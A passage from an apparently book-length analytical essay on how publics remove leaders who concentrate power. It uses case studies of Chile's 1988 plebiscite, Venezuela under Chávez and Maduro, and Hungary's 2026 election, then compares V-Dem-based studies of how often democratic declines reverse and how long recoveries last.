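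The turn against her did not last. The Janata government broke up in 1979 after two years of infighting, and prices were rising again. In January 1980 Congress won back nearly all the votes it had lost, and Gandhi returned as prime minister. In Uttar Pradesh, where the party had lost every seat three years earlier, it won 51 of 85. The opposition had split again, which helped Congress, but millions of people who had voted against her in 1977 must have decided they preferred her to the alternative.

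## From lost support to lost power

Indians voted Indira Gandhi out in March 1977, and she resigned as soon as the results were clear. Czechoslovakia's Communists governed for about twenty years after most people had stopped wanting them, because Czechs and Slovaks had no means strong enough to remove a government backed by Soviet tanks.

### What a public needs

Voting is the easiest way for the public to remove a leader, because each voter risks little and nobody has to face soldiers. It depends on a secret ballot and on someone outside the government who can check the count. The loser also has to leave, and it isn't obvious why he would while he still commands the army. In 2011, the political scientist James Fearon suggested that elections held at a known time and under known rules make it easier for people to resist together. If the government cancels the election or ignores the result,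 people all see it at the same time and know that others have seen it too.

People need some way to coordinate, because most resistance is dangerous for anyone who tries it alone. Suppose that a worker values taking part in a successful strike at 5 units and would lose 10 if the strike failed, because her employer would fire her. If p is the chance of success, she joins when

5p > 10(1 − p)

so she has to believe that success is more than two-thirds likely. If she can vote in secret instead, failure may cost her only 1 unit, for an hour in line, and a chance of one in six is enough. Her coworkers are making the same calculation. A strike that most of them want may therefore never start, though the same people will turn out for an election they expect to lose. Parties, unions and churches can change this by showing people how many others will join, which is one reason rulers break up organizations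 even when they tolerate private grumbling.

Defectors are people inside the regime who stop cooperating with it, such as a general who won't send troops or a police officer who tells reporters what the police have been doing. A commander who expects the ruler to fall is better off defecting early, so defections often follow a vote or a huge protest that shows how little support the ruler has left. Rulers try to prevent defections by paying senior officers well or involving them in crimes that a new government would prosecute.

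The public can also withhold its labor, taxes or obedience. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why so many people obey one man, and concluded that they could bring him down by ceasing to serve him. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent action on this idea in 1973. A ruler's power depends on the people who collect taxes, run power stations and guard prisoners for him. If a few hundred clerks strike, he can jail their leaders and replace the rest, but he can't replace half the workforce.

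How much leverage people have when they refuse to cooperate depends on how many of them the ruler needs. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year and needs 70 to pay its soldiers and officials. If all of it comes from taxes on ordinary people, the government runs short once more than 30 percent of them refuse to pay. If 60 units come from oil, more than 75 percent of taxpayers would have to refuse. Machines that did the work of clerks and soldiers would reduce people's leverage in much the same way.

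Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They attribute the difference largely to the number of participants, since peaceful campaigns attract more people and more of the regime's supporters defect to them. But organizers may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, so the true advantage of nonviolence could be smaller.

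### Chile, 1980 to 1988

The commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police seized power in September 1973. Many middle-class Chileans welcomed them after years of shortages and soaring inflation under the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, soon dominated the junta. Nobody had voted for him, and only part of the country welcomed this centralization of power.

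In 1980 the junta put a new constitution to a plebiscite and reported that 67 percent had approved it. There was no electoral register, and opponents had almost no access to television, so the figure is poor evidence of support. The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years as president, starting in March 1981. Before that term ended, the four commanders had to agree on a candidate for the next eight years, whom voters would accept or reject. If they rejected him, the government had to hold a competitive election about a year later.

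In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros uses the junta's own rules to explain why the dictatorship scheduled a vote on itself. The commanders legislated by unanimous agreement, and the navy and air force did not want an army president without limits. The commanders wrote rules to protect themselves from one another, and these rules later restrained Pinochet. The vote was also eight years away, and he expected to win.

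Chileans first tried other ways to remove Pinochet. The economy shrank by about 14 percent in 1982, and nearly a third of workers had no regular job. In May 1983 the copper miners' union called the first of several monthly protest days, when people banged pots and kept their children home from school. That August, Pinochet sent 18,000 soldiers into Santiago, and at least two dozen people died. Strikes did little because the state copper company could fire strikers and easily replace them with others who needed the work. The protests faded in 1986, after left-wing guerrillas nearly killed Pinochet and he declared a state of siege. Most Chileans had probably turned against him by then, but there was no free vote or reliable poll in those years to confirm it.

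The fixed date solved several problems for the opposition. Its parties disagreed about Allende, the economy and whether to recognize the constitution, but they could campaign together for a "No" vote without a common program or candidate. Sixteen parties eventually did. They also knew how long they had, and spent much of that time persuading people to register. About nine in ten eligible Chileans did so. To postpone the vote, Pinochet would have had to break his own constitution, which his commanders also relied on.

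Those rules also made the vote fairer than Pinochet might have liked. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose members had been chosen by the regime's own institutions, narrowly ruled that an independent electoral court had to supervise the plebiscite. In the last month of the campaign, each side got fifteen minutes of free television a night. The No campaign used its time for songs and jokes as well as testimony from victims.

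Officials counted the ballots in public at each polling table, and party representatives could watch and copy down the result. The No campaign had people at nearly all of the roughly 22,000 tables, who sent the figures to its computers by telephone, fax and courier. A separate civic group estimated the result from a sample of tables. On the evening of October 5, 1988, the government announced that Yes was ahead 57 percent to 40, based on fewer than one table in 200. It then released results very slowly, while the opposition's much larger count showed No clearly ahead. Anyone who considered falsifying the total knew that the opposition could point to the tables where the numbers were wrong.

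Around midnight, Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a former interior minister who had campaigned for Yes, said on television that No had won. Soon afterward the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters the same as he entered the presidential palace. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the other commanders to sign a decree giving him emergency powers, and that they refused.

In Chile's 1988 plebiscite on extending Pinochet's rule, the No side won 56 percent of valid votes to 44, with about 97 percent of registered voters taking part. Pinochet lost even though the economy grew by about 7 percent that year, though that growth may help explain why so many people voted for him.

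The parallel count and the split in the junta probably depended on each other. Matthei had his own sources and might have known the result anyway, but a public count made it much easier for him to say so. If the junta had been united, Pinochet could have ignored the count. The United States had also warned the government not to cancel the vote, which made cancelling it riskier. Moss and colleagues still judge that forces inside the country did most to restore Chilean democracy.

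Opposition leader Patricio Aylwin won the election of December 1989 and took office the following March. Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, and unelected senators helped his allies block reforms until a constitutional change in 2005. The public therefore removed him as president in 1990 but took another fifteen years to recover much of the authority he had gathered.

### Venezuela, 1998 to 2026

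Hugo Chávez, an army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency six years later with 56 percent of the vote. His support came disproportionately from the poorest voters, according to a textbook update published by Bloomsbury. In the election for an assembly to write a new constitution, his allies coordinated their candidates and won 93 percent of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, while their opponents split their votes among too many independents.

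In *Hugo Chávez and the Legalization of Dictatorship in Venezuela*, Suárez (2026) describes how the 1999 constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. It also made the electoral council a separate branch of the state, but over time the council came to favor the president. The constitution let voters recall a president halfway through a term, and Chávez's opponents later tried to use this right twice.

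Chávez's opponents first tried force and strikes. In April 2002, officers removed him for two days, until loyal troops and crowds of supporters brought him back. That December, managers and workers at the state oil company joined a national strike to force him out, and oil output fell as low as a tenth of its usual level or less. Chávez fired about 18,000 employees, nearly half the company's workforce, and hired replacements. Production mostly recovered within months. The company, which earned most of the country's foreign currency, now employed people who owed their jobs to the government. Chávez had also learned from the coup which officers to remove.

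These attempts failed partly because public opinion had not turned against Chávez, who won a recall referendum in August 2004 with 59 percent of the vote. But the referendum also made open opposition riskier. The government distributed a list of the millions of people who had signed the petition for it. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and his colleagues later matched those names to household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent after the list came out. Also in 2004, Chávez's majority in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies.

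Oil then made Chávez much less dependent on taxpayers. The price rose from about $10 a barrel in late 1998 to more than $100 in 2008, and oil came to supply about 95 percent of export earnings and 60 percent of government revenue. He spent much of the money on clinics, subsidized food and other programs for the poor, and the official poverty rate fell by almost half. The oil income won him sincere support and also let him rely less on his opponents.

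In December 2007 Hugo Chávez lost a vote for the first time, on 69 constitutional amendments, including one to end presidential term limits. Students led the campaign against them, along with Raúl Baduel, the general who had helped restore Chávez to power in 2002. Chávez lost by less than two percentage points and accepted the result, but told his opponents that his side was "made for a long battle."

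Chávez lost because many of his supporters stayed home, not because opinion turned against him. His side received almost three million fewer votes than he had won a year earlier, while the opposition gained only about 200,000. In February 2009 he asked voters about term limits again and won with 55 percent. This time the amendment also covered governors, mayors and legislators, which gave them their own reasons to campaign for it. Suárez cites the legal scholar Allan Brewer-Carías, who blamed the result on the wording of the question, because it asked about expanding citizens' political rights. Baduel went to prison that year on corruption charges that he called political.

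After Chávez's death, Nicolás Maduro won the presidency in April 2013 by only 1.5 points. The next year the price of oil fell by half, and food and medicine became scarce. In December 2015 the opposition won 56 percent of the vote and 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, the first clear evidence of a lasting majority against the government. Officials still counted the votes, but winning gave the opposition almost no power. By then, strikers could no longer threaten the oil industry, Chávez's allies ran the Supreme Court, and officers who might have defected had lost their commands.

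Before the new Assembly met, the old one hurriedly appointed thirteen more Supreme Court judges. The court then suspended three opposition deputies over fraud allegations, which left the opposition just short of the two-thirds majority it needed to remove judges. When the Assembly swore the deputies in anyway, the court declared it in contempt and, in September 2016, voided everything it had done, as AS/COA's *Venezuela Update* describes. The opposition also tried to hold another recall referendum, and a writer in Americas Quarterly counted at least nine obstacles the government put in its way before halting it in October. He says Venezuela stopped meeting minimal democratic standards that month. Chávez had never allowed a fair campaign, but he had held competitive votes and accepted some defeats.

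More than 100 people died during four months of protests in 2017, but the army did not split. Its generals by then ran ministries, food imports and mines. Nearly eight million people, about a quarter of the population, eventually left Venezuela. Their departure probably helped Maduro, because many of them would have voted against him and hardly any could register to vote from abroad.

The opposition had one more chance to vote Maduro out in July 2024. The government barred the opposition's most popular leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so she campaigned for a little-known retired diplomat, Edmundo González. Each voting machine printed a tally sheet, and party witnesses had a right to a copy. The opposition collected sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines and posted them online. They showed González winning by about 67 percent to 30. The electoral council declared Maduro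 the winner with 52 percent and never published the results from each machine.

Chile's No campaign had used the same method, with weaker evidence. But in 1988 a Chilean air force commander told reporters who had won, and no Venezuelan commander did so in 2024. Venezuela's defense minister declared his loyalty to Maduro, police arrested more than 2,000 people in the protests that followed, and González fled to Spain. Generals who had profited from the government or taken part in its abuses had good reason to fear a new one. Chile's commanders also had reason to fear a new government, but their constitution let them keep their posts and a good deal of influence after giving up the presidency.

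In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges (Xinhua, *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections*, 2026). His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Maduro had lost power, but his party and most of the institutions it had built kept theirs. Nearly ten months later, Venezuelans still had no date for an election. In a speech on October 29, Rodríguez promised a vote under a new electoral authority but said the country's political horizon was "not measured by a date on the calendar" (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). In Chile in 1988, a scheduled vote had been the public's main advantage.

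Machado returned in October after ten months abroad, and the police have not arrested her. In November the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, outlined a schedule in which Venezuela would appoint a new Supreme Court and then a new electoral council, declare the presidency vacant and vote within six months, in the third quarter of 2027. Otero (2026), in *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas para las elecciones*, identifies the declaration of a vacancy as the main obstacle, because Rodríguez, whose Chavista movement has governed for 27 years, would have to step down before the vote.

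### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán called the two-thirds majority he won in 2010 a revolution at the ballot box. In 2011 his party, Fidesz, wrote a new constitution and passed it with no opposition votes. Fidesz also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and gave the chief prosecutor and the head of the media authority nine-year terms, more than twice the length of a parliamentary term. It created a budget council that could veto the budget, and if parliament then failed to pass a budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve parliament.

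Fidesz put hundreds of ordinary policies into *cardinal laws*, which only a two-thirds majority can change. Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, describes this as an attempt to tie the hands of the next ten governments. An opposition that won 51 percent of the seats could therefore have changed little, and Fidesz appointees could have brought it down over its first budget.

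Fidesz also rewrote the electoral law. Hungary had held its elections in two rounds, so opposition parties could compete in the first and unite behind the strongest candidate in the second. Fidesz abolished the second round. Of the 199 seats, 106 now go to the winners of single districts and 93 to national party lists. If one candidate in a district gets 25,000 votes and the runner-up gets 18,000, the runner-up's votes go to his party's list so that they aren't wasted, as in some other countries. But in Hungary the winner's list also gets the 6,999 votes the winner didn't need. The largest party therefore gains list votes from the same districts where it has already won seats.

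Scheppele (2026) adds in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that rural districts, where Fidesz was strongest, had far fewer voters than urban ones. Loyal village mayors bought votes and threatened to withhold benefits from people who might vote for someone else. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 and 2018 with less than half of the list vote.

On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 seats, including 96 of the 106 districts. Fidesz fell from 135 seats to 52 and from 54 percent of the vote to 36.7, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a study by the pro-democracy group D-Hub. With votes from abroad included, its share of the list vote was 38.6 percent. Turnout rose from just under 70 percent in 2022 to about 79 percent.

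#### Why Orbán lost

*How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen, 2026) puts most weight on the economy. Kelemen argues that many voters knew the government was corrupt but put up with it while their living standards were rising. At the end of 2022 the European Union began to suspend funds over corruption and the rule of law, which slowed growth and left Orbán with less money for his allies. In 2023 prices rose by 17 percent, the most in the EU.

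The timing suggests that this was not enough by itself. In the European Parliament election of June 2024, after the worst of the inflation, Fidesz still won about 45 percent of the vote and Tisza about 30. Tisza took the lead in most independent polls over the following months, when inflation was much lower, though growth remained weak. *Breaking the Spell* also notes that people had been dissatisfied for some time, and argues that the decisive change was the emergence of a challenger who looked capable of winning.

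Corruption's effect on Orbán's support is hard to separate from the economy's. Hungarian journalists had reported on corruption for more than a decade while Orbán kept winning elections. It probably hurt him more once people could compare their local hospital with his friends' estates and yachts. In early 2024 the public also learned that the president had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Fidesz had presented itself as the defender of families, so the scandal offended its own voters in a way that rigged contracts had not.

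That scandal made Magyar famous. He had worked within the Fidesz system for years, and his former wife had been Orbán's justice minister. He told Fidesz voters that the party had betrayed them, so they could switch without admitting they had been wrong. Unity alone had not been enough for the opposition in 2022, when an alliance of six parties lost to Orbán by about 20 points. Magyar largely bypassed those parties.

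Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, thinks that Orbán kept his base and lost because so many previously passive citizens voted. But a rough calculation suggests that Fidesz also lost roughly one supporter in five. Multiplying its share of the list vote by turnout gives about 38 percent of registered voters in 2022 and 30 percent in 2026. If it had kept them all, it would have been nearly level with every other party combined, even at a turnout of 79 percent.

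Magyar also solved a coordination problem in the countryside. Ésik describes villages where people kept their faces blank when politics came up, because the local party boss could decide who got a public-works job. Tisza built more than 2,500 local groups, and Magyar visited over 700 towns and villages. As his rallies grew and Tisza signs appeared in the windows of ordinary homes, people could see that their neighbors agreed with them. Kuran's theory of hidden discontent predicts roughly this pattern, except that independent pollsters had already found the majority. Ésik admits that he and many other observers hadn't dared to believe the pollsters.

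Insiders confirmed what the government's opponents had been saying. Shortly before the vote, former police captain Bence Szabó described on camera how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles inside Tisza. An army captain revealed that Orbán's son had promoted a risky military mission to Chad. Neither man could have removed the government himself.

Tisza won a majority of the list vote, so it would have won under a strictly proportional system too. But it would have had only about 106 seats, enough to form a government but 27 short of the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution. The electoral rules gave it that majority. Fidesz had assumed that it would always be the largest party and that its opponents would always be divided. In 2026 smaller parties stood aside, and the rules' double reward for the largest party went to Tisza.

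Orbán conceded by ten o'clock that evening. Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, suggests that Orbán didn't use force or large-scale fraud because his claim to govern rested on winning elections and Hungary's economy depends on foreign investors who might have left. Volunteers were also watching polling stations in villages with a history of vote-buying. The size of the defeat must have mattered too, because a few thousand stolen votes could not have changed the result. Nobody knows what he would have done after a narrow loss.

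#### Taking the system apart

Tisza moved quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). On July 13 parliament approved a constitutional amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen. Euronews' *Hungarian parliament removes President Tamás Sulyok from office* (2026) quotes Magyar calling such officials "Orbán's political puppets." Sulyok ended the dispute a few days later by signing the amendment, according to ABC News' *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026).

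The government also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to intimidate civic groups, and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. It decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, changed the membership of the Constitutional Court and began to restructure public broadcasting. It also created a way to recover €16.4 billion in frozen EU money and planned to cut the number of cardinal laws, including those on farmland, the central bank and the state audit office.

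Other damage is harder to repair. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) points out that a new leader has no spare civil service or judiciary, so Magyar has to work with many people who went along with the old system. He also inherited an empty treasury. Carothers (2026) explains in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that recovering assets will be slow because Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal. Countries that vote out a government like Fidesz's often slide back within a few years.

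Tisza now holds the same powers that Orbán had and has no coalition partner to restrain it. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, calls the 2026 result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz won almost the same shares of votes and seats. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes Magyar as dismantling Orbán's system with its own tools. Hungary's democrats would have been alarmed if Fidesz had passed a retroactive term limit that in practice applies to one man.

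Magyar's defenders can reasonably reply that Fidesz designed its system so that only a two-thirds majority could undo it. A government that refused to use such a majority would have to leave Orbán's appointees in place. Kelemen thinks that nearly unconstrained power may be what the task requires for now, but that democracy will later need strong opposition parties that are also committed to it. The only other parties in parliament are Fidesz and one on the far right.

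The best test will be whether Tisza gives up the electoral advantage that brought it to power. It has promised a new constitution, with a referendum, and then a more proportional electoral law that would make two-thirds majorities less likely. *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* (Tüske, 2026) reports a timetable of one and a half to two years for the electoral law. Tisza had 68 percent support after its first hundred days, so it would gain more than any other party from keeping the existing law.

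### The levers compared

| Lever | Chile, 1988 | Venezuela, 2007 | Venezuela, 2024 | Hungary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted vote | Yes, and the junta accepted it | Yes, and Chávez accepted it | The opposition proved the count, but Maduro ignored it | Yes, and Orbán accepted it |
| Coordination | Sixteen parties and a fixed date | Students and opposition parties | One candidate and a network of witnesses | One main challenger and local groups |
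| Defectors | The air force commander and a former minister | A retired general | None with enough power | A former insider, a police captain and an army captain |
| Labor, taxes or obedience | Strikes had failed | Weak since the oil strike | Weak | Not tried on a large scale |

Whether the ruler depended on people who were free to refuse him mattered more than strikes and tax refusal, which did not decide any of these votes. Pinochet needed the signatures of three other commanders, and Orbán needed European money and foreign investors. Maduro mainly needed his generals, whom he had made dependent on him.

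## How often concentrated power has been reversed, and for how long

The public removed a centralizer in Chile and Hungary but failed to in Venezuela, and three countries can't show which outcome is more common. The V-Dem Institute has ratings for nearly every country going back more than a century, so researchers can count how often declines in democracy are reversed and how often the recoveries last. Two teams did this in 2025 and seemed to reach opposite answers. One found that most of the recent declines had been reversed, while the other found that nearly 90 percent of recent recoveries had not lasted.

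### From expert ratings to episodes

V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to rate, for example, how free the press is and how fairly officials run elections. A statistical model combines their answers into indexes. The Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, covers the qualities on Robert Dahl's list, such as clean elections and free expression.

Democracy scores fluctuate from year to year, so researchers need rules for what counts as a decline. An episode of autocratization begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or barely changes for five years. Episodes of democratization follow the same rules in reverse. A U-turn is an episode of autocratization followed by one of democratization, with no more than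 five years between the last year of decline and the first year of recovery.

The researchers who devised the U-turn rule chose five years because most countries hold at least one election in that time, which gives a government's opponents something to organize around. Their 2024 working paper, also called *When Autocratization is Reversed*, acknowledges that the limit is arbitrary. It separates two similar cases in Argentina, where the military regimes that followed the coups of 1966 and 1976 each lasted about seven years. The gap between decline and recovery was five years in the first case, which counts as a U-turn, and six in the second, which doesn't, even though the second recovery, in 1983, is the one that lasted. Chile after 1973 and Czechoslovakia after 1948 don't count either, because their gaps were much longer.

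### How many declines turned around

*When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that research, identifies 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 102 (52 percent) became U-turns. In the last 30 years the share was 73 percent. The average U-turn took eight years from beginning to end, and 90 percent of them restored or improved on the country's earlier level of democracy.

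The 73 percent is probably too high, because it leaves out declines that are still going on. A recovery can end a decline within a year, but a decline that levels off without a recovery counts as finished only after five stable years. If ten countries began to decline in the same year, and five recovered after four years while the other five kept declining for fifteen, a researcher who looked after ten years would find that every finished decline had been reversed. In the working paper, which used slightly earlier data, counting the 40 unfinished declines as unreversed would have lowered the share of declines reversed over the whole period from 48 percent to 40 percent.

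The 90 percent figure is also partly a result of how restoration is defined. A country counts as restored if its final score is within 0.10 of its starting score. Because a recovery must be at least 0.10 to count, almost any country that fell by less than 0.20 and then made a U-turn meets this definition. A country that dropped from 0.60 to 0.42 and climbed back to 0.52 counts as restored, although it regained little more than half of what it lost.

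Many of these episodes began in countries that were already autocracies. *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (Nord and Lindberg, 2025) includes only episodes that began in democracies and counts 64 since 1994. These are more relevant to whether a public can take back power it once shared.

| Outcome of declines that began in democracies, 1994–2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 8 |
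| Democracy broke down, then returned in a U-turn | About 22 |
| Democracy broke down, with no U-turn | About 19 |
| Not yet known | 15 |

Democracy usually broke down once a decline had begun, but it came back in about half of those cases. Boese, Edgell and colleagues argue in *How democracies prevail* (2021) that avoiding a decline and surviving one are different abilities. Fifty-four percent of democracies have had no decline since 1994, but only about one in five that began to decline avoided a breakdown. Breakdown was less likely in countries with strong courts or a strong democratic past. Richer countries were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no clear difference once a decline had begun.

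Stopping the decline early also seems to matter. In the successful cases, the decline stopped about four years after it began, and the recovery started about two years later. Nord and Lindberg found no democracy that broke down and then returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary, which changed governments after sixteen years, may become another exception.

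They conclude that democrats have to act early, which is sensible advice but goes a little beyond the evidence. Governments that lasted ten years may have been stronger from the start, with more oil money or a more loyal army, and might have survived an early challenge as well. Luo and Przeworski's model gives a reason to think that delay itself does harm, because each step makes the next vote less likely to remove the leader. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

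### How long recoveries last

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. It counts a recovery as lasting if the country's democracy score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. More than four-fifths of recoveries before 1994 met this standard. Only two of the 21 since then have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

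Their figure for the recent period is 10.5 percent, which is two out of 19 and doesn't match their count of 21 recoveries. Five of the 21 had ended only in 2022, the last year of their data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Without those five, the share is two out of 16, or 12.5 percent. The correction hardly changes the finding, but the finding rests on few cases.

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail. The first is that the old government's appointees stay on. After Law and Justice lost Poland's parliamentary election in 2023, the Constitutional Tribunal it had filled and a president allied with it blocked much of what the new government tried to do. In 2025 another candidate backed by the party won the presidency. The second reason is that new governments find they like the powers they inherit. The third is that foreign governments now spend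 less money and effort supporting democracy abroad.

Zambia is an example of the second problem. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed on a treason charge, won the presidency in 2021 after promising to restore the rule of law. He made it legal to criticize the president. But the economy stayed weak, people grew frustrated, and his government began to obstruct opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Nord and colleagues' working paper opens with Zambia as a model U-turn, but by 2025 the V-Dem Institute was describing the country as sliding back into autocracy.

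According to AlterNet's *Still 'at risk'*, both teams see modern democratic declines as different from those before the 1990s, when coups and revolutions toppled most of the democracies that fell. This difference may explain why older recoveries lasted longer. Much of a military regime's system ends when the soldiers give up power, while an elected centralizer leaves behind laws, judges and a party that can win again.

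### Why both findings can be true

After reexamining the data and interviewing both teams, Vox concluded in *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) that their results were more consistent than they looked. Nord and colleagues asked whether countries recovered, while Bianchi and colleagues asked whether they stayed recovered. The teams also used different thresholds. Suppose a country's democracy score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs back to 0.68 and then slips to 0.62. Nord and colleagues would count this as a successful U-turn and consider the final slip too small to be a new decline. Bianchi and colleagues would count it as a failed recovery, even though the country is still a democracy and most of its citizens may not have noticed the slip.

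A drop of 0.05 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings, which V-Dem stresses, so some of the failed recoveries may be little more than noise. But noise should have affected the older recoveries too, and most of those did not fail.

The 73 percent of declines that turn around and the 10.5 percent of recoveries that last describe different groups of countries, so multiplying them does not show that fewer than 8 percent of declines end well. The 73 percent includes two groups that the 10.5 percent leaves out. The first is autocracies that became harsher and then somewhat milder. Just over half of the U-turns that Bianchi and colleagues reviewed for 1900 to 2022 were in countries that were not democracies at the start or the end. In Tunisia, the score rose after President Kais Saied's seizure of power in 2021 only because he held elections again, which most parties boycotted.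 The second group is countries such as South Korea, where democracy declined in the 2010s but never broke down.

A safer calculation starts with the 49 finished declines in democracies since 1994. Two led to a breakdown and then a recovery that held for five years. Another five recoveries were too recent to judge, and Bianchi and colleagues did not follow eight countries because democracy never broke down there. If all thirteen turned out well, the total would be 15. By this strict standard, between 4 and 31 percent of declines ended in a lasting recovery. The range is rough because the two datasets end a year apart.

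Somer and McCoy made a third count to try to isolate gradual decline under elected governments. They required at least five years of continuous decline and excluded any decline as fast as a typical coup. Of the 25 countries that qualified since 1990, four had returned to their original level of democracy: Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka. Nine were still declining, including Hungary, which held an election four days after the count was published. Six had started to recover but then slipped back, and another six had only recently started to recover.

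This count is the bleakest, but it also leaves out the most successes because it includes only declines that lasted at least five years. In Nord and Lindberg's data, the average successful case had stopped declining after about four years, so the minimum probably excludes many of them.

Whether a country's recovery counts as successful can depend heavily on the criteria used. Somer and McCoy list Sri Lanka as the only country whose recovery has lasted more than five years, while Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of a failed recovery. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but in 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with the former president, Mahinda Rajapaksa. The attempt failed, and Mahinda's brother Gotabaya won the next election. Somer and McCoy require a country's score to stay above its starting point, which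 can happen despite events like these.

### How long leaders stay, and how they go

In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) count leaders instead of index scores. They identify 27 cases since 1999 in which an elected president or prime minister eroded democracy. Only two, in Nicaragua and Venezuela, ended in a fully authoritarian system. In 20 cases the leader left before reaching that point, and 15 of the 20 successors stopped the erosion or reversed it.

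These figures are more encouraging than the others partly because a successor who merely stops the damage counts as a success, whether or not the country recovers what it lost. Zambia is on the list of countries that voted out a leader who had concentrated power. The leaders stayed in office for nine years on average, close to the ten-year point after which Nord and Lindberg found almost no full recoveries.

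A leader's departure is also weak evidence that the public turned against them. Six of the leaders lost an election, usually after a surge in turnout. Another six left because of term limits. Andrés Manuel López Obrador was still popular when he left office in Mexico in 2024, and he could accept the limit more easily because an ally he had picked would succeed him. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's party encouraged him to step aside in 2017 because it feared losing with him. His successor turned against his legacy, and the country became more democratic until 2022, though its democracy has since begun to weaken.

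Populists are a different group, since some leave democratic institutions alone. The economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020, and found that they tended to stay in office longer than other leaders. Good economic results don't explain their longer tenure, because fifteen years after a populist took office, income per person was about 10 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. That is a loss of about 0.7 percent a year, and voters can't see what their incomes would have been without it.

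### What the counts leave out

None of these datasets records whether people had welcomed the centralizer, so V-Dem's counts mix hated coups with popular presidents. Its U-turns also include foreign conquest. Thirteen countries were in the middle of a U-turn in 1944, many of them in Europe, where the Nazi occupation had destroyed democracy and Allied armies were about to make its return possible. The Dutch, for example, had never turned against a leader they once trusted. Corrales and Stokes come closest to counting welcomed centralizers, because all of their leaders had been elected, but their list is short and covers less than three decades.

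The five-year limit excludes slow reversals, which matter more for this question than their number suggests. Chileans voted Pinochet down after fifteen years, and Czechs and Slovaks got rid of the Communists after four decades, but both cases count as declines that did not turn around.

The quickest successes are missing as well. When Congress rejected Roosevelt's plan for the Supreme Court in 1937, American democracy had not declined by anything like 0.10, so there was no episode to reverse. Some of the democracies with no decline since 1994 may have had leaders who tried something similar and gave up. A list of declines doesn't show which ones, so it understates how often people notice in time.

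Memory is a worse guide than any of these datasets. Hitler and Pinochet are famous because they did great harm for a long time, and the crowds of 1989 because they won so suddenly. Hardly anyone outside Lesotho knows that democracy there declined and then began to recover in 2017. People who reason from the cases they remember will tend to think that centralizers either last for decades or fall within weeks, but the average U-turn takes eight years and few people abroad hear about it.

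## Authority handed to institutions and machines rather than leaders

V-Dem's ratings cover national governments, so they miss authority that people hand to a treaty organization, a monopoly supplier or a computer system. These centralizers raise two problems that are usually smaller with leaders. The first is *attribution*, or working out who is responsible for a harm. Sri Lankans knew who had banned fertilizer imports, but a British household with a rising water bill can blame the company, the regulator or a minister. The second is *dependence*, or how much people and organizations have built on an arrangement and would lose if it ended. A country can swear in a new president in a day, but replacing its currency disrupts every loan, wage and pension that uses the old one.

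### European integration

In 1951 six countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Later treaties added trade, farming and competition policy, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 committed most members to a single currency. National parliaments gave up these powers over four decades, while most voters took little interest. In 1970 the political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described a *permissive consensus*, in which people approved of European unity in general and left the details to politicians.

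The share of people who called their country's membership in the European Community "a good thing" rose from 57 percent in spring 1985 to 72 percent in spring 1991 (Debomy, 2025). It then fell to 65 percent in a survey for the European Commission just after governments signed the Maastricht Treaty (Eurobarometer, *Public Opinion in the European Community*, 1992), and to 46 percent by spring 1997 (Eurobarometer, *Public Opinion in the European Union*, 1997).

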